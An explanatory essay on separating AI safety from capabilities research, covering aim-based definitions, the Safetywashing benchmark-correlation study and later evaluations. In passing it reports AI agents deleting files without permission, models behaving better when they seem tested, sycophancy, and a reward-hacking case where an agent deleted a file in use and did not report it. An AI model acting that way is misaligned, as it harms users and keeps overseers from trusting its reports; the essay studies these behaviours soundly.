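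The fairest comparison for AI research is with medical research, where the distinction between treatment and enhancement is harder to apply than it is in a clinic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a form of non-invasive brain stimulation that researchers first tested on healthy people to see if it made them more creative; therapeutic uses followed. Funders sometimes state their aims. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, said that a programme on faster learning would try to "advance capabilities beyond normal levels" as well as restore lost function. Whatever DARPA intended, a method for faster learning could still help stroke patients.

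### Repair compared with what?

Boorse could define disease as a shortfall because he could compare people with the rest of their species. AI models have no species, and comparing each model with its contemporaries would not work for long. On Cooper and colleagues' index, the scores of leading models have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so a model that was typical then would now seem deficient. To tell repair from improvement, people need another baseline, such as the model before the intervention, the course development would have taken without it, or the performance the developer intended.

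Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes software. The agent completes 60 per cent of a set of long tasks, and in one task out of 50 it deletes files without permission. A university team invents a training method that makes the agent check its plans before acting. Unauthorised deletions fall to one task in 500, and the agent now completes 70 per cent of the tasks. The company had specified a completion rate of 65 per cent and no unauthorised deletions. Its engineers were about to release an update that would have let the agent complete the same additional tasks, also bringing the rate to 70 per cent, but would not have reduced the deletions.

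On any of the three baselines, the drop in deletions is a gain in safety. But they give different results for the extra completed tasks:

- Compared with the old model, the project added ten percentage points of capability, so it is partly capabilities research.
- Compared with what would have happened anyway, it added none, so it is purely safety research.
- Compared with the specification, the first five points repaired a shortfall and the other five were an improvement.

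The old model is the easiest baseline to check, because researchers can keep a copy and test both versions. An "alignment tax" is measured against this baseline. It is the performance a system loses when its developers align it, and it is negative if the aligned system performs better. However, the result depends on which earlier version researchers choose. If safety training makes a model worse at mathematics and a later project restores that skill, the project is an enhancement compared with the model just before it, but a repair compared with the original.

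Anyone who cares about differential progress, or about what difference a grant will make, needs to know what would have happened anyway. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds this baseline into an economic model of a laboratory that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the baseline, the shares stay at 50, 5 and 45 per cent, and AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months. Gan measures every other policy by how many months later than in the baseline each level of capability arrives.

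Gan also asks what a regulator would most want to know before committing to fixed shares. In one main version of the model, the regulator's choice could leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would. Knowing whether safety research also advances capabilities would remove that gap, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Such spillover shortens delays and reduces the losses to customers, so a regulator who knew about it would require more safety research. These results depend on assumed risks and on the regulator getting a free and perfect answer about spillover. Given these results, the line between safety and capabilities research seems worth drawing even when nobody knows how well safety research works.

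A funder has to guess the reference path, which an economist can stipulate, and people guess differently. The post on differential acceleration argues against speeding up AI progress in skills such as conceptual reasoning, partly because the same weaknesses may be holding back both alignment and capabilities research. One respondent, who has worked on a dataset for improving such skills, replies that companies are already trying so hard to improve general capabilities that a small project will add little. The post's author finds it hard to believe that the easy gains in safety-relevant skills are still available when those in the overlapping capabilities have all been made.

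The respondent sees no conflict and compares the situation to that of one of the last speakers of Ainu, a Japanese minority language, who could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without being able to make them better at debating ethics in English. This is a good reply if conceptual reasoning is as separable as a language, which is the point in dispute. The respondent is more worried about capabilities that would help an AI take over but that companies aren't trying to train, such as finding flaws in the schemes people use to control it. Since nobody else is working on them, a small project could make a large difference.

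Using the developer's intention as the baseline doesn't reliably separate repairs from improvements. Developers want their systems to do nearly everything better, and if they can write the specification as they like, they can call any improvement a repair. Doctors can do much the same by inventing new diagnoses. The developer's intention may still seem the most natural baseline, because AI systems, unlike human beings, have designers, and mechanics already repair cars to a manufacturer's specification.

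One way to limit this baseline is to count only what a system is trying to do. In *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a contributor defines alignment this way and lists faster chips and the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, as advances in capabilities alone. The person who started the discussion replies that more computing power also improved alignment, because it made GPT-4's answers closer to what users wanted than GPT-3's. This reply uses a broader baseline, since more computing power helped the model achieve what people intended but may not have changed what it was trying to do. The narrower baseline is better for sorting research, although it is much harder to find out what a model is trying to do than how many tasks it completes.

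Funders have the best reason to compare a project with what would have happened anyway, even if they have to guess. A regulator checking compliance would do better to compare the new model with a saved copy of the earlier one. A company that advertises a ten-point gain to investors and then tells the regulator that the same change only fixed a fault is switching baselines to suit its audience.

### Where AI differs from medicine

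People who take an enhancement usually expect to benefit from it themselves, and they bear most of the physical risk. This is a large part of the case for leaving them alone. The feared harm from more capable AI would fall on everyone, including people who never use it. In Gan's model, the danger is a permanent loss of human control. Critics of medical enhancement also worry about other people, since an enhanced elite might leave everyone else behind, but few people think a healthy adult taking growth hormone could endanger the whole population. This difference gives people more reason to care which side of the AI line a project falls on, but it doesn't make projects easier to sort.

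Research results also spread and compound, unlike the effects of an operation on one ankle. Developers can apply a training method to any number of models, and better models speed up further research. Gan assumes that, with the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the start. A small capability spillover early on could therefore bring forward much of the progress that follows. According to the post on differential acceleration, faster progress also leaves less time for safety projects that can't be hurried, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how companies use their chips.

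But safety research compounds too. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Taking a constant extra share of computing power from customers for safety research would reduce this to about 58 per cent. Concentrating the extra research early on would reduce it to about 52 per cent with the same loss to customers, because early knowledge lowers all the later risks. Compounding therefore makes both safety and capabilities research matter more. It also makes the line between them less useful for sorting projects, because a project's largest effects may come long after a funder has to classify it.

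Finally, a rival can use what a safety team publishes. When doctors prescribe a drug off-label, regulators and professional bodies can hold them to account. A training method doesn't need a prescriber, so a laboratory that reads about a way to improve a model's philosophical reasoning can immediately try it on chip design. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that even vague details may be enough to reproduce a technique. This weakens any line that depends on how the original team uses its work, and it strengthens the case for assessing projects before publication, because no one can control the uses afterwards.

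What a team releases may matter here as much as what it studies. The respondent who defended work on conceptual reasoning agrees that techniques tend to carry over from one subject to another, but expects a dataset on a narrow subject, such as recordings of philosophers talking, to carry over less. A rival could also use the recordings, but they would probably help its chip design less than a new technique would.

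## The view that a researcher's aim draws the line

If nobody can foresee what a piece of research will lead to, it may be easier to ask what the researcher is trying to achieve. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, suggested a definition of this kind in reply to *Defining alignment research*. He would say people are doing alignment research if their research goals are mainly about how to make AI systems aligned, and capabilities research if their goals are mainly about how to make them more capable. Ngo's *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, on the Alignment Forum, contains much of the argument that followed.

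Kokotajlo explained the difference by what people wake up thinking about. Some wonder how to design a training run that will result in AGI. Others suppose their colleagues have already built it, using roughly today's methods and the standard alignment techniques, and wonder whether the system would be aligned and how to improve the odds. He thought it very important that many people move from the first group to the second, but cared much less about which kind of alignment research they did. Ngo would like more people to work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Kokotajlo thought it might even do harm if people moved to agent foundations from scalable oversight, which develops ways to supervise AI on work that humans can't easily check.

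### Why start from aims

Kokotajlo's main argument is practical. People usually say what they are trying to do, and he thinks these stated aims are easier and less subjective to judge than the research itself. Researchers also know their own goals much better than they know what their work will lead to in ten years. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* explains that effects are hard to judge because most of the ways a capabilities project might help alignment depend on things that haven't happened yet. People can therefore argue for any conclusion, and they will want the one that favours their own work.

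Even if researchers could forecast a project's effects perfectly, they could still dispute whether it should be done, because they disagree about which effects are good. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo contrasts Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who considers most existing research useless or harmful, with Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and has defended research on it. They could agree about Christiano's aim and still disagree about whether he should have done the work.

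Aims also affect what a researcher does next. Suppose two people discover that a model behaves better when it appears to be in a test. An engineer who wants a better product might check that customers rarely see the bad behaviour, then move on. Someone worried about deception would want to know what else the model does when it seems to be unobserved. Ngo makes a related point, though not in support of Kokotajlo, that companies seldom produce highly secure software unless some team makes security its main priority. He also grants that people motivated by alignment have tended to choose more valuable research directions. One can accept this as evidence that aims predict useful work without using aims to define the field.

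Kokotajlo offered his definition as advice. He told Ngo that he was mainly urging people towards more useful work rather than judging them, and that he wasn't discussing which research to publish or restrict. He favours publishing nearly everything and thinks companies should publish more than they do. He also thinks grantmakers should ask whether a proposal looks useful for alignment, whatever its author intends. The definition works well for someone choosing a career, because people can examine and change their own goals, but funders and regulators would need another way to draw the line.

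### People who only want to understand

Ngo asked how the definition would classify someone whose only goal is to understand how neural networks work. Kokotajlo answered that a person who is truly not trying to build AGI or to align it is doing basic science, which is neither alignment nor capabilities research. He would still prefer such a person to switch to alignment, for example by studying neural networks to find out how an AGI trained with RLHF would behave if it had a real opportunity to seize power and plenty of time to think about it. But he felt more strongly that people should leave capabilities research.

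Basic science is a sensible third category. Medicine has a similar category, since a physiologist who measures how healthy kidneys filter blood is neither treating nor enhancing anyone. Basic science differs from the "applications research" that Ngo put outside both categories, because applications researchers try to make models perform better, though only at narrow tasks.

A lot of research might aim at neither safety nor capabilities. Ngo observed that many interpretability researchers want to understand neural networks, and that many people in agent foundations want to understand agency. People in AI safety expect this work to help alignment more than capabilities, but that is a hypothesis about its effects and need not be any researcher's goal. Many safety funders want to support curious scientists, and to do so they have to estimate those effects rather than rely on the researchers'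 aims.

### Training a frontier model in order to study it

Ngo's other case is a team that trains a frontier model (one of the most capable yet built) so that researchers can study it and make progress on alignment. He would bet that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way. If alignment is the team's primary goal, its work counts as alignment research, even though a company with no interest in safety might do almost exactly the same work.

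Whether Kokotajlo has to accept this depends on which goal he means. The team's immediate goal is to make a more capable model, and its members presumably wake up wondering how to design a training run, which is how he described capabilities researchers. Their further goal is alignment. Classifying research by its immediate goal gives the more natural answer here, but it would also make a lot of interpretability count as basic science, because its immediate goal is to understand a network. Classifying research by its further goal keeps interpretability within alignment research, but also includes anything that someone sincerely believes will help.

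That drawback could be serious. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo describes how people at OpenAI used alignment to justify work that made models more capable. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the push to scale up OpenAI's early language models to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and a significant part of his argument was that this would help alignment research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo also remembers John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, presenting WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet, as an alignment project. The argument was roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, which became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

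Ngo's history of GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests that a researcher's aim may do little to settle whether work is safety or capabilities research. As he understands it, Christiano opposed the scaling strategy inside OpenAI, while Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on alignment there, supported it. They seem to have wanted much the same thing but disagreed about whether larger models would help bring it about. Ngo joined OpenAI only in 2021, so he relies on other people's accounts of this period, and he says he can't be confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

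*What just happened?* describes an even more permissive argument, made by some people who defended rapid progress in AI because it would use up the easy gains and leave later progress slower and less dangerous. If a researcher's further goals determine what counts as alignment research, anyone who sincerely believed this could speed up AI in almost any way and still be doing alignment research. Building automated alignment researchers is a less extreme case, which *did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) lists among the kinds of "alignment research" that closely resemble work to maximise capabilities. Its purpose is plainly alignment, but an AI system that is good at alignment research will probably be good at other AI research too.

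### Chris Olah and the trouble with motives

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, is one of the best-known interpretability researchers. Ngo thinks Olah has done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment. He finds it odd that, on Kokotajlo's definition, someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether Olah was an alignment researcher. Having talked to Olah, Ngo is confident that he cares about alignment. But Ngo can't tell whether Olah's motives are 90 per cent alignment and 10 per cent curiosity or the other way round, and he doubts that anyone could meaningfully measure this.

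Every definition has borderline cases, but Olah is a central figure in the field, and a definition that can't place him isn't much help in sorting researchers. A better defense is to separate the goal of a piece of work from a person's reasons for doing it. A surgeon who removes an inflamed appendix purely for the fee is still treating the patient. Similarly, a researcher might study deception in AI models because it is a fascinating puzzle, and the project's goal would still be to detect deception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research this way, by what a project aims to do. Readers can often learn that from the paper without knowing the author's motives.

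Kokotajlo refers sometimes to goals and sometimes to motivations in the exchange, and much of Ngo's criticism is about motivations. Ngo first objects that scientists should judge the research itself, because breakthroughs have often come from people whom established scientists disliked. He adds that curiosity seems to be one of the best predictors of important discoveries, citing Darwin and Newton. For an interpretability team, he would much rather hire someone fascinated by neural networks who rarely thinks about alignment than someone who cares deeply about AI going well but finds the networks dull.

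Another commenter told Ngo that they would make the opposite choice, citing Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who in their view gets a lot of leverage from trying to make the techniques useful. They noted, though, that Marks builds on work by people who didn't start from a practical goal. Separately, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called Olah's work "approximately irrelevant to alignment" and said that Olah's motivation explained this. When someone asked whether he was inferring the irrelevance from the motivation, he said no. He had based that judgement on his own detailed view of the alignment problem, and thought Olah's work about as relevant as that of the top capabilities researchers. So Habryka judged the research by its content, as does Ngo, who rates it very highly.

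Ngo also objects that a test of motives favours insiders. Grantmakers already fund "alignment research", and he fears that under Kokotajlo's definition the money would go to people who use the right phrases. Workshop invitations, career coaching and mentorship might go to them too. Some academics are already wary of the field. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". An academic with that suspicion could run the same experiments as an insider and still fail the test.

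Kokotajlo agreed that nobody should award grants based on such phrases or on membership in a community, and thought Ngo had attributed to him a view he didn't hold. His reply answers the objection to his own proposal. But other people could still use the definition in ways he never recommended, and it is hard to keep a definition of "alignment research" from influencing decisions about alignment grants. Judging the project's goal instead of the person's motives would make the favouritism less likely, although applicants can also learn to state the right goal.

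### When people misjudge or misstate their aims

Kokotajlo relies on people knowing their aims and reporting them honestly. *What just happened?* gives reasons to doubt that they do, at least inside companies trying to build AGI. Ngo writes that people there made self-serving assumptions about what would have happened without their work, which helped them deceive themselves and others about their motivations. The projects that seemed most important also tended to bring money, prestige and closeness to power.

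A researcher can be wrong about their own aim or about the effects of their work. Someone who mainly wants prestige may believe that they mainly want to make AI safe, and they will then get the wrong answer if they apply Kokotajlo's definition to themselves. Someone else may sincerely want to make AI safe but wrongly convince themselves that a bigger model will help. The definition correctly classifies this person's work as safety research, even if the bigger model turns out to be dangerous.

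TW123 suggests that disputes over the line are often really about whether someone is a good person. This fits an aim-based definition better than any other, since people usually blame someone less for harm they were trying to prevent. In a later comment, Ngo asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research "to figure out who to ostracize". By then he had become sceptical of good intentions as a defence. In *What just happened?*, he says that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. That seems a reasonable standard for the head of a laboratory, whose record can be checked, but it is less useful for judging a student with no record.

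### A doctor's intention to heal

Medicine could also define treatment by intention, so that a doctor treats a patient whenever the doctor is trying to cure or prevent a disease. This definition would fit many cases. The surgeons who amputated Jane's crushed legs injured her further to save her life, and the operation was clearly treatment. A team that trains a frontier model to study it might say that it is also taking a harmful step for the sake of a good result.

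But the surgeons control the whole operation, and the patient who loses her legs is the one whose life they save. The team can't promise that its company will use the model mainly for safety studies, and people who never agreed to the experiment share the risk. If the company sells the model before the studies are finished, it will have taken the harmful step without getting the good result. A regulator could make this less likely by requiring the company to complete the studies before release, which would be more useful than asking the team what it intends.

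A doctor's intention is also weak evidence that a treatment works. For centuries doctors bled patients in the hope of curing them, so bloodletting was treatment by the standard of intention, but it often made patients worse. Intention wouldn't help an insurer decide whether to cover growth hormone for Billy, the healthy boy with very short parents, either. His doctor may want to spare him years of teasing, and may even believe that shortness is a disease. Daniels would still ask whether Billy has a disease, because in his theory a patient's claim depends on the patient's condition.

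### What an aim can settle

A line based on researchers' aims is coherent if the people using it allow for basic science and say whether they mean a researcher's immediate goal or the further goal it serves. Mixed goals blur the line but don't make it contradictory. Researchers who are honest with themselves can classify their own work fairly easily. This is harder for outsiders, who have to rely on what researchers say or on the goals stated in their papers.

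Whether the line matters depends on who is using it. Kokotajlo wanted to persuade people to devote their careers to a different question, and a researcher's aim is the right thing to look at for that purpose. Someone assessing danger learns much less from the aim. If two laboratories train identical models, one to study deception and the other to sell software, their aims may affect how they test the models and who can use them, but a thief would get the same capabilities by stealing either one.

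## The view that measured effects draw the line

Someone worried that a model will be stolen might ignore its developers' intentions and measure how their work changed the model. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued for something like this since 2022, when he and Mantas Mazeika published a paper with only a little data. In 2024, they and ten colleagues published a much larger test in *Safetywashing*, which defines safety research as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements".

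The researchers wanted to measure effects because they distrusted argument. For most areas of safety research, they list plausible reasons to work on each and equally plausible reasons not to. For example, one might argue that resisting malicious inputs is a separate skill from general intelligence, since people with a strong resistance to poisons aren't any cleverer than others. One might also argue that a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks, so the problem will go away on its own. Plausible as they are, neither argument shows what happens when developers build a bigger model.

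Hendrycks and his colleagues hope researchers can separate safety from capabilities without first agreeing on a theory of how AI might go wrong, much as Boorse tried to define disease without appealing to values.

### From test results to a correlation

The method needs results for the same group of models on both ordinary capability benchmarks and benchmarks that people use to measure safety.

1. Put the capability results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The study used 12 benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, among other things.
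2. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for too much.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to another. Statisticians call this set of weights the first principal component.
4. Calculate the weighted sum for each model. This is the model's capability score. If B is the rescaled table and w is the list of weights, the scores are B multiplied by w.
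5. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, and reverse its scale if necessary so that a higher score means a safer model.
6. Rank the models by capability and again by safety, then calculate the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 100 per cent if they are identical, −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

The researchers calculated capability scores for 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. The score accounted for 78.3 per cent of the variation in benchmark results among the base models and 70.8 per cent among the chat models. A single number can summarise most of the differences in these results because models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at nearly everything else. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest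 chat models in the sample, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

As a check, the researchers also correlated the safety results with the computing power used to train each model. They had figures or estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models, and the correlations were usually similar.

### What rises with capability

These are some of the correlations for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (per cent) |
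|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7 |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer to a rival's | 62.1 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2 |
| GCG | Resisting attacks that a computer search generates | −28.4 |
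| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attacks that people wrote | −31.4 |
| TAP | Resisting attacks that another AI model refines | −42.8 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Doing little harm in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5 |

GCG, Human Jailbreaks and TAP all test resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. More capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting them, and they were also more sycophantic. But they did much better on the benchmarks laboratories had been using to measure alignment, ethics and truthfulness, so a company could raise its scores simply by training a bigger model. The researchers conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are open to this kind of misuse.

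They judge whether these correlations are high by comparing them with the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 67.5 per cent. By that standard, MT-Bench looks more like a capability benchmark than actual capability benchmarks do. The comparison is a little unfair, because the capability score averages out the quirks of individual benchmarks, so anything related to capability will correlate better with the score than with any one test. Since the score explains 70.8 per cent of the variation, a typical capability benchmark must correlate with it at roughly 84 per cent, the square root of 0.708. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench still come close to that, but Chatbot Arena falls well short.

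The researchers treat any correlation below 40 per cent as low. But with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70 per cent. This uncertainty matters little for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, because their correlations are so strong, but a benchmark near the cut-off might fall on the other side with a different sample of models.

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but they gave opposite results. The researchers suggest that ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it tends to behave. A more capable model will know more about most subjects, including ethics, but it won't necessarily act on that knowledge. The distinction seems helpful, although the researchers warn against relying on it without measuring.

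Benchmarks that test models against attacks also gave mixed results. ANLI, a set of language problems that its creators chose because they fooled the models of the time, had an 81.5 per cent correlation with general ability. It may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 it no longer did. If a benchmark can start out measuring safety and end up measuring capability, any classification based on correlations needs a date. The researchers accept this and recommend rechecking benchmarks whenever training methods change.

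The weapons benchmark, WMDP, tests knowledge, and the correlation is negative only because the researchers count wrong answers as safe. In one sense, WMDP measures capability as well as any benchmark in the table. But a company can't improve its safety score by training a bigger model, so the researchers consider the benchmark safe from safetywashing. The result also supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier point that capabilities have a mixed effect on safety.

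### Two measures of calibration

A well-calibrated model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. If it states 70 per cent confidence in each of 1,000 answers, about 700 should be correct. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to rely on a system. *Safetywashing* compares two measures of calibration, and lower is better for both. Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0.

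Suppose model A always gives a confidence of 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. Model B always gives 99 per cent and is right 95 per cent of the time. Counting only the answer each model chooses, the results are:

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.049 |

Model A's Brier score is (0.6 × 0.4²) + (0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.24. Model B's is (0.95 × 0.01²) + (0.05 × 0.99²), or about 0.049. A therefore ranks first on calibration error and B ranks first on the Brier score, although people use both to measure calibration.

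The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. One is the square of the calibration error, and the other is accuracy multiplied by inaccuracy. For model B, these are 0.04² = 0.0016 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The second part shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy, so a very accurate model gets a good Brier score even if it is overconfident. Across the chat models, the correlation with accuracy on a broad test of knowledge was 95.5 per cent for the Brier score and 20.1 per cent for calibration error.

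But suppose a team retrains model B to give 95 per cent confidence without changing its answers. Its Brier score improves slightly, from 0.0491 to 0.0475, entirely because of better calibration. The Brier score is misleading for comparing different models, but it works well for testing a method on one model whose accuracy stays the same.

### From a benchmark to a research project

The same point applies to every correlation in the study. A correlation across models describes a benchmark, but people who sort research want to know about a project. Grip strength correlates with general fitness across a population, yet a physiotherapist can strengthen a patient's grip without improving the patient's heart. Similarly, ETHICS scores rise with capability across models, but a team might raise one model's score by making it follow its existing knowledge of ethics more consistently, without making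 it better at anything else. A low correlation also doesn't show that a project leaves capabilities unchanged. Someone could improve resistance to jailbreaks with a training method that also improves reasoning.

Capability and safety may also be correlated because companies that can afford larger models spend more on safety training too, which would make both rise together even if neither affected the other. But among base models, which have had no such training, the correlation with capability was still 69.7 per cent for TruthfulQA and −65.6 per cent for sycophancy, so differences in safety training can't be the whole explanation.

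Scalable oversight is where the study's benchmarks differ most from the research they are meant to represent. The researchers tested QuALITY and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and found that scores on both follow capability closely, as one would expect of hard questions. People working on oversight use these questions to test whether a supervisor who doesn't know the answer can get it from a system that does. The study didn't measure how well the supervisor does with a given method, which is the score that matters. *Safetywashing* replies that current evaluations in this area don't separate safety from general capability, and that much of the work amounts to getting better answers to questions. That may be true of much of the work, but a correlation between capability and scores on the question sets can't establish it.

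A more direct way to classify a project is to apply its method to a copy of a model, then compare the copy with the original on tests of safety and capability. *SEDATE* (2026) describes such a test for an intervention on a small set of a model's neurons. It compares seven models with and without the intervention on five capability benchmarks, including reading comprehension, school mathematics and summarising news articles. Like most such tests, this one is designed to detect damage to the model. A funder worried about capability spillover could use the same comparison to look for gains, but would need harder benchmarks, since a model that already solves nearly all the mathematics problems has little room to improve.

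Such tests can also make a damaged model look safe. Researchers usually measure safety by how often a model refuses harmful requests, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), although some now count whether the refusal is helpful. A method that makes a model refuse everything will look very safe by the usual measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that guards against this. The company, which tests AI models and publishes the results, gives each model harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. It combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. It also plots the result against its measure of general capability, which is close to what Hendrycks and his colleagues recommended.

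The two kinds of evidence can work together. Suppose that, across models, each extra point of capability goes with two extra points on a safety test. A new method raises one model's capability by 3 points and its safety score by 10. The trend predicts a safety gain of only 6, so the other 4 points are differential progress. If the change in safety is ΔS, the change in capability is ΔC and the slope of the trend is b, the formula is:

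differential progress = ΔS − (b × ΔC)

If the safety score had risen by only 5 points, the result would be −1. The model would be safer than before but less safe than is typical for models of its new capability. Where safety usually falls as capability rises, as with sycophancy, the slope is negative, so a method that improves capability without changing sycophancy counts as differential progress. The formula uses the trend across models as its baseline, but other baselines are possible, and the result also depends on the benchmarks.

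*Safetywashing* rejects the suggestion that researchers should simply hold the model constant, on the grounds that this is too weak a safeguard. In early work on robustness (whether a system copes with distorted images, for example), researchers proposed measures that controlled for general ability, but later researchers went back to measures that rise with capability. Warnings from benchmark designers haven't worked either. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes clear-cut questions only as a contrast with its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear-cut questions have a correlation of 76.8 per cent with capability, but Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety. The paper therefore favours benchmarks on which companies can't improve their scores by building bigger models.

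That is good advice about which scores to trust in a press release, but it doesn't make a correlation the right test of a project, especially when a regulator can insist on seeing the results for both copies of the model. Correlations do have the advantage of being available before the work starts. A before-and-after test requires a finished method, but a funder has to choose between proposals. The funder could reasonably ask someone proposing to improve TruthfulQA scores why the next generation of models won't do it anyway. Hendrycks and his colleagues want safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist as models grow, and a correlation is quite informative for identifying them.

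### Later studies

Researchers have added to this evidence since 2024, but none seems to have repeated the whole analysis on current models. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) discusses the worry about safetywashing and groups safety benchmarks by the meaning of their prompts. This can show which subjects the benchmarks neglect or cover twice, but not whether their scores correlate with capability, since one question about poison might test a model's knowledge while another tests its willingness to help.

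The closest thing to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which examines four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks covered enough models for a broad comparison, and they ranked the same 18 models differently. A developer who chose an agent by its score on one of these benchmarks might have chosen a different agent using another.

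The study also shows how fragile these correlations can be. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour by agents, and AgentHarm tests whether it goes along with harmful requests. Across the first seven models, the correlation between the two benchmarks was −64 per cent, which suggested a trade-off between recognising unsafe behaviour and refusing harmful requests. Across 18 models, it was 2 per cent. The 2024 study used more than 18 models, but not many more.

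R-Judge also gives a score of 0.690 to a program that answers "unsafe" every time. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, even though all five can tell safe behaviour from unsafe to some extent. Following the advice to design safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability wouldn't rule out useless ones. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would meet that standard. *Safetywashing* itself warns that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

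More encouragingly for the measurement view, AgentHarm scores had a 72 per cent correlation with scores on a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. A model's tendency to comply with harmful requests therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, distinct from how much it knows. After the same adjustment, the researchers found no association between any of the three broad safety scores and how well models completed ordinary tasks, though with so few models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

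### Similar capability, different conduct

The models in the 2024 study are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but the latest results suggest that capability does not determine how current models behave. If it did, a separate measure of safety would have little left to detect.

Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and lets models admit that they don't know an answer. Besides accuracy, the company reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. This guessing rate is a sensible measure for separating conduct from capability because, like calibration error, it doesn't automatically improve as a model gets more answers right. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) put the rate at 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model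 in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

Carbon and Opus 5.5 make the best comparison. In November they scored 60 and 59 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of capability, yet Opus 5.5 guessed more than four times as often as Carbon. However, the company ran Opus 5.5 at its "max" effort setting and Carbon at "high", and effort may affect guessing. The index also gives 5 per cent of its weight to not guessing (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If it uses the guessing rates directly, the gap of 39 percentage points accounts for about two points on the index. Without it, Opus 5.5 would be about a point ahead of Carbon instead of a point behind. The two would still be about equally capable, so the difference in guessing is hard to attribute to capability.

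Argon shows how much a capability score can depend on the choice of tests. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored the model at 53 points, level with GPT-6 Astra, partly because Argon guessed less than earlier Google models. In October, after the company replaced or revised several tests, the two models scored 50 and 57. Anyone who compares safety with "general capability" therefore has to specify which list of capabilities they mean, and the 12 benchmarks in the 2024 study are no more official than Artificial Analysis' tests.

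Cheating by AI agents varies even more. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures "reward hacking", in which an agent finds a way to pass a task's checks without doing what the user wanted. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

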